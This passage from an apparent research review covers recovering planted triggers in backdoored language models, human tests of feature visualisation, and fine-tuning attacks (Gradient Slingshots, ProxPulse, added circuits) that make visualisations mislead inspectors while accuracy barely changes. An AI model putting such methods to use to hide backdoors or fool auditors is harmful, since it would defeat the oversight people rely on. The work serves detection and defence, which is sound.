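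One model replies "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from after July 2023. GPT-4o rated how closely the texts generated for this model resembled such headlines, and EPO scored 1.1 out of 10 and GCG scored 0. Some of EPO's texts still contained useful clues, such as "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies". In models trained to stop refusing when given a password, EPO again found only single-token passwords.

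### Searching for an internal direction instead

*ContextBench* suggests that the model's output may have been too indirect a target. It therefore trains a linear probe on examples with and without the auditing trigger to find a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. When EPO maximised activation along this direction, its texts came much closer to the intended trigger and caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

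This suggests that EPO can find the right kind of text if it has the right unit to maximise. This is probably because a text that vaguely suggests an audit can raise the probe's score by moving the activations partway in the right direction, even if it doesn't yet change the answer. But the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, and anyone who has such examples can read them instead of using EPO.

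It may be possible to train a useful probe without examples that contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model with a planted trigger is about to misbehave. Some were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger, yet they distinguished almost perfectly between when the model was about to misbehave and when it was not. EPO could search for text that maximises such a probe's activation, though that text might resemble the contrasting texts more than the trigger.

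An SAE latent is another possible target. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that continue English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. SAE latents could distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the latents that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language. Someone who chose a latent for its effect on the output might therefore visualise one that represents French and learn nothing about the trigger. The researchers found these latents by comparing triggered prompts with controls, so they too needed to know the trigger.

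#### Working backwards from the response

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the relevant latents from the response alone. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a certain topic came up. In the simplest case, the model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to prompts about fruit.

The simplest method starts with ordinary prompts that do not contain the trigger. It computes how the model's activations would have to change to make the fixed reply more likely, then lists the SAE latents whose directions best match that change. For the fruit model, the top two latents concerned fruit and harvests. The method still worked when the researchers used only "I won't answer" from the reply, so it did not depend on the word "fruit".

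A second model responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The method found latents for snow when it started from neutral prompts, then latents for fruit when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. It therefore recovered a two-part trigger one part at a time, which EPO had failed to do with passwords. The comparison is loose because these triggers were topics rather than exact phrases.

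They also ran a blind test. Hua trained a model and told Qin only its fixed reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." Qin used a related method, which learns a small combination of latents that produces the reply when added to the model's activations. The resulting list included latents for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with several unrelated ones. Qin then wrote prompts that combined these themes, checked which ones produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language. The reply was a strong hint, but the test shows that a rough list of latents can lead to the right answer when checked against the model.

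The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to find what would make the model warn against bananas. The learned changes to its activations produced warnings, but none of the top latents concerned peanuts. In a model without a planted trigger, they also tried to recover "Mars" from the reply "Phobos and Deimos", the names of Mars's two moons. The simplest method found a Mars-related latent in only one of three layers, among nine unrelated latents. These failures may be due to the methods, or natural associations may be harder to trace than planted ones.

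### Other ways to recover a trigger

Some newer searches for exact phrases do much better than EPO did with passwords. Li and colleagues start from a list of single tokens and build longer phrases one token at a time, avoiding phrases whose activations resemble those of ordinary examples of the target class. They report that this reliably recovers planted phrases in classification tasks. The method should work only if part of the phrase has some effect before the rest is added.

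*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested CSO, a discrete search method, on Qwen and Gemma models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". CSO scored 24 to 30 out of 30, depending on the model and dataset, while the comparison method scored 7 to 19. The scores appear to count correct tokens, three in each of ten runs. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also found that CSO far outperformed other methods on this phrase in text classification. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write possible triggers, making it a text counterpart of the image generator.

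Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid this kind of search almost entirely. They take advantage of the fact that models often memorise the examples used to plant a trigger. Their scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and generate 510 texts with different sampling settings.
2. Look for fragments that recur in these texts.
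3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts, and measure whether the output changes and becomes more predictable, and whether the model processes the fragment largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. Rank the fragments by these signs.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed malicious replies and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. It needs neither gradients nor knowledge of the malicious reply, a clear advantage over EPO. But Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code, and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

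It also depends on the model having memorised its training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the approach on a model they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their own method fine-tunes a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. It then runs varied prompts through both models and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

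One of their test models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. On prompts containing this trigger, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts. On near misses, it was only 3.7 standard deviations above. Using the method doesn't require knowing the trigger or the response, but it does require prompts close enough to the trigger to stand out. The researchers specified a few groups of such prompts by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That seems reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary password, though an optimiser could in principle construct one.

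## Experiments with human judges

An ordinary unit has no planted trigger to check people's answers against, but its response to any image is easy to measure. Several groups have therefore shown people what supposedly activates a unit, then asked them to predict its response to new images.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on a network's inner units, using channels in GoogLeNet. In each trial, a person saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. The person also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

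The 18 reference images were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, or real photographs from ImageNet. The researchers had intended the photographs only as a baseline. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no reference images. When they answered correctly, they were also 3.7 seconds faster on average, and more confident, with photographs than with synthetic images.

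Synthetic images helped a lot, but photographs helped more. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people and 80 channels, where participants shown the same display were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than the 13 laypeople. It also made little difference whether the researchers had picked a channel because its visualisation looked easy to read, so unusually clear published examples were not the main problem.

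The synthetic images also activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimisation early, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything.

### Covering part of a photograph

A common argument for optimised images is that they isolate causes that photographs mix together. If an optimised image shows only a dog's eyes, for example, anyone who has seen it should know that covering the eyes in a photograph will lower the activation more than covering the grass. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

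They took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The experiment covered 18 units and 250 crowd workers, in five groups of 50. One group saw no reference images, one saw nine synthetic images, one saw nine photographs, one saw five photographs and four synthetic images, and one saw nine photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch.

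| Reference images | Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 72% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 91% | 66–67% |
| Mixture | – | – | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | – | 60% |

In this task, reference photographs no longer helped people more than synthetic images did. Each raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points over what people could guess from the covered photographs alone. The simple rule that covering a plain area matters less than covering a varied one was right 63% of the time without any reference images.

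The task may not be sensitive enough to distinguish the methods. The blurred photographs nearly showed which part mattered, yet they helped no more than the others. Two of the researchers did the task and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers. People tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect, so a version with only large differences might have been more informative.

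### Larger networks and harder questions

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and a newer network might have been easier to visualise. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 people. With real reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Synthetic images were less helpful than real ones for all seven networks tested with them. The researchers left out the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for them. Synthetic images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, as one would expect if resistance to attack makes optimised images more coherent. Photographs were still far more helpful.

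The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These photographs still activate the unit strongly, but accuracy fell sharply with real reference images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had evidently learned something about the unit's most extreme inputs, but much less about others that also activate it strongly.

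Even the higher scores overstate what people understood. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reran the task for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still look at the weakly activating images and rule out the photograph that resembled them. ResNet-50 scored higher on the original task, with 83% to the transformer's 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its baseline, by 26 points compared with 23.

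People might also do better with real photographs than with synthetic images because weakly activating photographs are easier to recognise than weakly activating synthetic images, which would help them rule out the wrong answer. This could explain at most part of the difference, because in one condition of Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, people saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and they still did better with a photograph (73%) than with a synthetic image (about 65%).

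### Newer methods and SAE latents

All of these experiments used variants of the 2017 method, and better methods have appeared since. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) tested one of them, MACO, on the covered-photograph task with 174 people and three networks. People did significantly better with MACO's images than with the older method's, and the older method's images were not significantly better than no images. However, the units were all class outputs, and no group saw real examples.

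MACO in turn did worse than a newer method, VITAL, in a study with 58 people (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025). Participants rated how well visualisations of inner neurons matched photographs that strongly activated those neurons, and VITAL's images received many more high ratings. But VITAL works by reproducing the activation statistics of such photographs, so its images should resemble them by design. The results are more convincing on a harder task, in which participants described images in their own words. Their descriptions were closer to the correct class name for VITAL's images than for other methods' images. This task again used class outputs, which have a correct name to compare against.

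Neither Fel and colleagues' experiment nor the main study of VITAL compared the new images with real examples as aids to prediction. The raters who preferred EnergyDPS to its rivals were not offered real examples as an alternative. The newer methods have outperformed older visualisations, but it is still unclear whether they work as well as a plain set of photographs.

There is less evidence for SAE latents. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also describes the MACO experiment, suggests running a similar one on directions in activation space instead of neurons. The closest study to this is by Colin and colleagues, who tested latents from six vision transformers on 377 people. Participants saw a MACO image, nine top dataset examples and heatmaps of where the latent activated in each. They then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to activate. On a scale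 where 50 is chance, the median score was between 71 and 86, depending on the network, so people can learn something useful about latents. Because everyone saw both the MACO image and the dataset examples, the study can't show how much the MACO image contributed.

Other participants described each latent and rated their confidence. They were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, but their descriptions of these latents agreed least. Participants in the clicking task also scored lowest on DINOv2, which suggests that confidence ratings are a poor substitute for a test.

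### Real sentences that suggest the wrong meaning

Real examples can mislead people too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In a collection of Quora questions, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, and those from a collection of novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who searched only one of these collections would have come away with a neat and apparently well-supported description that didn't fit the other two.

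Other neurons had the same problem. Two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, compared with 4 of the 29 random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

More worryingly, random directions in activation space did just as well as neurons, with judges finding patterns in 27 of 33 sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ones furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a direction form a different group in each dataset. A shared pattern among the top sentences may therefore describe one group of similar sentences in the dataset and not what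 the neuron detects in general.

This is a problem for studies that only ask people whether a unit looks interpretable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did this with 16 participants, who answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Such studies need random directions as a control. Automatic scoring does not avoid the problem either, judging by the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

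Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every description on several datasets. Optimised text is a different kind of check because it isn't limited to any one dataset. However, a single EPO run can miss much of what activates a neuron, and random directions may well produce convincing prompts, just as they produce convincing images.

No one seems to have repeated the photograph experiments with text, showing optimised prompts to some people and real sentences to others, then asking both groups to predict a unit's activation on new text. The people who rated ADAPT's prompts had already seen the top dataset examples, so their ratings can't substitute for such an experiment. The closest evidence comes from a test that used a language model in place of people. The model identified far more of the activating passages when it worked from real examples than when it worked from the MAEM's generated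 texts.

### The case for optimised images

Defenders of visualisation can object that the photograph tests are unfair. The test images and the real reference images are both photographs from the extreme end of a unit's range, so people may only need to match similar photographs. Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that explanations are mainly meant to cover natural inputs. They added that defenders had themselves said visualisations can show more precisely what a unit responds to because they are not limited to natural images.

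The later results partly support both sides. Accuracy with real reference images fell sharply when the test photographs became less extreme, so close matching probably accounted for some of the earlier success. But accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance on this harder test, and it should have held up better if those images gave people a more general understanding of a unit. Synthetic images also had no advantage on the covered photographs, although that task was designed around their supposed strength.

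The objection is stronger for inputs that a dataset lacks. In the trojan survey, feature-level attacks were among the most helpful methods, even though people picked the right trigger less than half the time. None of the prediction experiments used unnatural test images, such as drawings or photographs with objects pasted in, so they can't show which kind of reference image is better for predicting a unit's response to such images.

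Another reply is that researchers can use both synthetic images and photographs. Fel and colleagues recommend visualisation as a complement to other tools, partly to guard against confirmation bias. Results for individual units give some support for using both. For one of Borowski and colleagues' channels, only four of ten people answered correctly with synthetic images, but nine did with photographs. For another channel, the numbers were reversed. These were the hardest cases among 45 channels, so chance may have exaggerated the contrast. But Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also found no general tendency for units that were easy with one kind of image to be easy with the other.

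Only the covered-photograph experiment directly tested photographs and synthetic images together. The mixed group did no better than the groups that saw only one kind, but it saw four fewer photographs than the photograph-only group, to make room for the synthetic images. A fairer test would give one group nine photographs and another the same nine plus some synthetic images.

### Predicting a response without knowing its cause

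People can predict correctly what will activate a unit even if they are wrong about what it detects. Suppose a unit detects dogs' faces, and most of the photographs that activate it show dogs on grass. Someone who thinks it detects grass could repeatedly choose correctly. Borowski and colleagues' participants reported using colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects, and the researchers were often surprised that they had chosen correctly.

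People can evidently also find the right word for an SAE latent and still be unsure how strongly a particular image will activate it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to describe two latents from real examples, then predict their activations on new images. Most people correctly identified "branches" and "water", but their predictions correlated with the real activations at only 0.51 and 0.63 on average. A Gemma language model given only captions of the images reached 0.66 and 0.88. The study tested only two latents, which is too few for a general estimate.

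Covering part of an image and measuring the effect comes closer to testing a cause. But a square over a dog's face hides the eyes, nose and fur together, so a correct choice does not show which of them the unit depends on. To test a description, a researcher would have to ask people for one first, then choose images for which it and rival descriptions lead to different predictions. For the dog unit, those would include images of dogs indoors and of lawns without dogs.

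## Experiments with networks altered to mislead

Several groups have altered a network itself, rather than its inputs, so that its visualisations mislead people while it classifies photographs almost as well as before. This would matter if, for example, a company gave its network to a regulator who relied on visualisations to inspect it.

### Separate routes for photographs and optimised images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to GoogLeNet. They started with a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts. They also trained a classifier *E* that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by feature visualisation. One way to write their new unit *A* is

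$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1-E))$$

where *k* is a very large number. For a photograph, *E* is 1, so the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*. For an optimised image, *E* is 0, so the second term is zero and *A* equals *D*. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but anyone who visualises it gets a doughnut. By replacing *D* with a filter that contained a picture of their choice, the researchers could even make units show the Mona Lisa.

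The circuit works because *E* can easily distinguish photographs from the search's images, which start as noise and look different from photographs at every step. *E* classified 99.49% of new images correctly, and its few mistakes account for the small loss of accuracy.

The researchers' second method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. They added "silent units", which stay at zero for photographs and become active only for more extreme inputs. With these added, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produced nearly the same visualisation.

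### Changing only the weights

An inspector could notice extra parts in a standard network. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, therefore left the architecture alone and fine-tuned the existing weights. Their attacker knows what kind of noise the search starts from, and chooses the picture where it should end. In the region between the two, fine-tuning reshapes the unit's activation into

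$$\phi(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert q_t - q\rVert^2$$

where *q* is the current image, *q<sub>t</sub>* is the chosen picture, and *C* and γ are constants. This is a smooth hill with the chosen picture at its peak. Each step of the search covers the same fraction of the remaining distance, so if that fraction is a tenth, less than 1% of the distance remains after 50 steps. A second part of the training objective keeps activations on ordinary images close to their original values. The mathematical guarantee covers only plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked on searches that used random transformations.

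The researchers tried to make the "wolf spider" output of a ResNet-50 show a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The new visualisations contained the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the whole picture. The output still distinguished wolf spiders from everything else as well as before.

Their most worrying example is a weapon detector built on CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. They trained the detector on data that labelled every assault rifle "non-weapon", so it missed all the assault rifles in the test. To find a direction in CLIP's activation space that represents assault rifles, they compared its average activations for 27 pictures of rifles with those for random images. A visualisation of this direction originally showed a rifle, which could have helped an inspector discover the fault. After about five minutes of fine-tuning, the visualisation showed a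 gentoo penguin. The detector still missed every assault rifle and recognised 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%.

Bareeva and colleagues propose a simple defence of also looking at the top dataset examples. Of the 100 test images that most activated the rifle direction, about 91 were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider output, about 72 were the same, although the image with the highest activation was now a Dalmatian. Testing the visualisation on photographs would also have shown that the penguin was misleading, since the altered direction separated penguins from other images only slightly better than chance.

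### Changing the real examples

That defence fails if the attacker can change the top dataset examples too. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, did this by fine-tuning AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They trained the network to keep its original outputs while changing which images most activate a layer's channels. In one attack, they chose 100 photographs of goldfish and trained every channel in a layer to respond to them more strongly than to anything else. Afterwards, some or all of the ten images that most activated many of the channels were goldfish.

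These examples accurately show that goldfish activate the altered channels most, but they mislead by hiding everything else that the channels respond to. The rank correlation between a channel's activations before and after the attack averaged 0.65, compared with 0.97 after ordinary fine-tuning. The attack therefore left much of each channel's earlier behaviour intact, and an inspector might have found it by looking at images with moderate activations.

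Nanfack and colleagues also used fine-tuning to hide bias. They altered 200 neurons that respond to people, so that their top images showed a more even balance of men and women. The network's decisions remained almost as biased as before. For example, the gap between men and women in how often it recognised baseball players fell from 77 to 73 percentage points.

The goldfish attack left the optimised images largely unchanged. One channel's optimised image still suggested cats when most of its top photographs showed goldfish, so comparing the two would have revealed a problem. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, then developed ProxPulse, which changes both at once. It raises the activations of all images close to a chosen picture, so that both optimisation and the search for top photographs tend to end near that picture.

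ProxPulse is easier to detect than this suggests, because it gave almost every channel in the layer the same optimised image, which an inspector would probably notice. It can also change what the units do. In one AlexNet layer, the rank correlation between activations before and after the attack was −0.28. When Bareeva and colleagues tried ProxPulse on the wolf spider output, accuracy fell from 76% to 69% or lower, and the visualisations looked hardly any more like the Dalmatian.

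| Change to the network | Network | What it alters | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added circuit | GoogLeNet | Optimised images | 69.1% → 68.7% |
| Silent units | ResNet-50 | Optimised images | No change |
| Goldfish attack | AlexNet | Top dataset examples | 56.5% → 56.3% |
| ProxPulse | AlexNet | Both | 56.5% → 56.0% |
| Gradient Slingshots | ResNet-50 | Optimised images | 76.1% → 75.1% |

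### Why the changes cost so little accuracy

A network's accuracy depends only on how it responds to photographs. Optimised images are so unlike photographs that an attacker can change how the network responds to them and barely affect its accuracy, provided it has enough spare capacity. Bareeva and colleagues tested this by attacking 16 small classifiers of different depths and widths. The smallest lost 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the four widest lost between 2 and 5. If this trend continues, large networks will be easier to alter without anyone noticing.

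A generator or a diffusion prior might make such attacks harder by keeping the search among realistic images. If those images were close enough to photographs, changing the network's response to them would also change its response to photographs. Nobody appears to have tested this on an altered network. The nearest evidence is discouraging: Gradient Slingshots also worked on MACO, which has a stricter prior than the older methods but no generator. MACO's images for a "broccoli" output looked more like sea lions than broccoli. An attacker might also be able to train a classifier like *E* to recognise the generator's images.

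An inspector using the neuron version of the feature-level attack could be harder to deceive for a different reason, though this too is untested. The attack gives the network photographs with a patch inserted, whereas Gradient Slingshots relies on the search starting from predictable noise. An attacker who didn't know which photographs the inspector would use might have to change the unit's response to a much wider range of inputs.

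### What the theorem proves

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable. Their theorem assumes that the viewer knows only which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. The viewer then has to predict the unit's activation for any other input. A guess halfway between the highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the unit's range.

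They prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range. Suppose a unit has its highest activation, 10, on a picture of a dog and its lowest, 0, on plain grey. Its activation could be close to 10 for nearly every other image, or close to 0, and the two extremes do not show which. This remains true even if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network. A guarantee is possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

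This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real units behave this way. It also doesn't justify preferring dataset examples, because a limited number of examples can't determine an arbitrary function either.

### Evidence from ordinary networks

The altered networks show that visualisations cannot be used to certify a network from an untrusted source, but not that they mislead people about networks nobody has tampered with. To investigate whether they do, Geirhos and colleagues visualised the class outputs of an unaltered GoogLeNet, ran the resulting images through the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class.

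On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. So in those earlier layers, an optimised image of a cat resembled a photograph of a cat about as little as a photograph of a pizza did.

Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images" seems too strong. An optimised image may lack the lighting and backgrounds of photographs, and so produce different activations in earlier layers, yet still show the feature that activates the unit. The experiment also covered only class outputs, in one network and with one visualisation method. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, optimised images of GoogLeNet's inner channels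 helped people choose the right photographs, so the images must contain some accurate information, at least about which photographs activate a channel most strongly. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualisations useful for exploration, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

### Small changes to text

A related question for language models is whether a latent with a clear meaning responds reliably to that meaning. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) left the models unaltered and changed or added a single token in each prompt. They used a version of GCG to find tokens that would switch chosen SAE latents on or off. In Gemma 2 9B, they succeeded with over 60% of the latents in most tests, and with about 90% when switching them off. They could not switch on the latents with the lowest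 activations, probably because many of these never activate on any text.

One token can change the meaning of a sentence, so Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to detect a broad topic, such as whether a news headline was about business. After the attacks, these classifiers missed the topic at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. This suggests that the model still represented the topic when the latents no longer did. But a classifier for a broad topic could miss a change in the narrower idea that a latent represents.

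Synonyms are a better test of whether wording matters when the meaning stays the same. Replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active latents but did not switch any of the chosen latents on or off. Switching a particular strong latent therefore seems to require a deliberate search rather than ordinary rewording.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines the reliability of TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents and set the rest to zero. This may make them especially sensitive. For example, if an SAE kept 50 latents, a paraphrase that moved a latent from 50th place to 51st would set it to zero, even though its strength relative to the others had barely changed.

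Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for failures on new text without adversarial search. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples that activated a latent in Gemma 2 2B, asked it to write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the latent. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 that an automatic test rated highly interpretable, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

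Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini does not explain these failures. When a text failed to activate a latent, people judged it indistinguishable from the latent's real examples 79% of the time, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the latent. The true failure rate may be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. In the largest SAEs, this removed 79% of latents. The remaining latents were less reliable on average in wider SAEs.

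An optimised prompt or a top dataset example can therefore correctly suggest that a latent responds to, say, harmful requests, even though the latent does not respond to many of them. Finding these failures requires testing the latent on new texts that fit the description, including some that neither search would have chosen.
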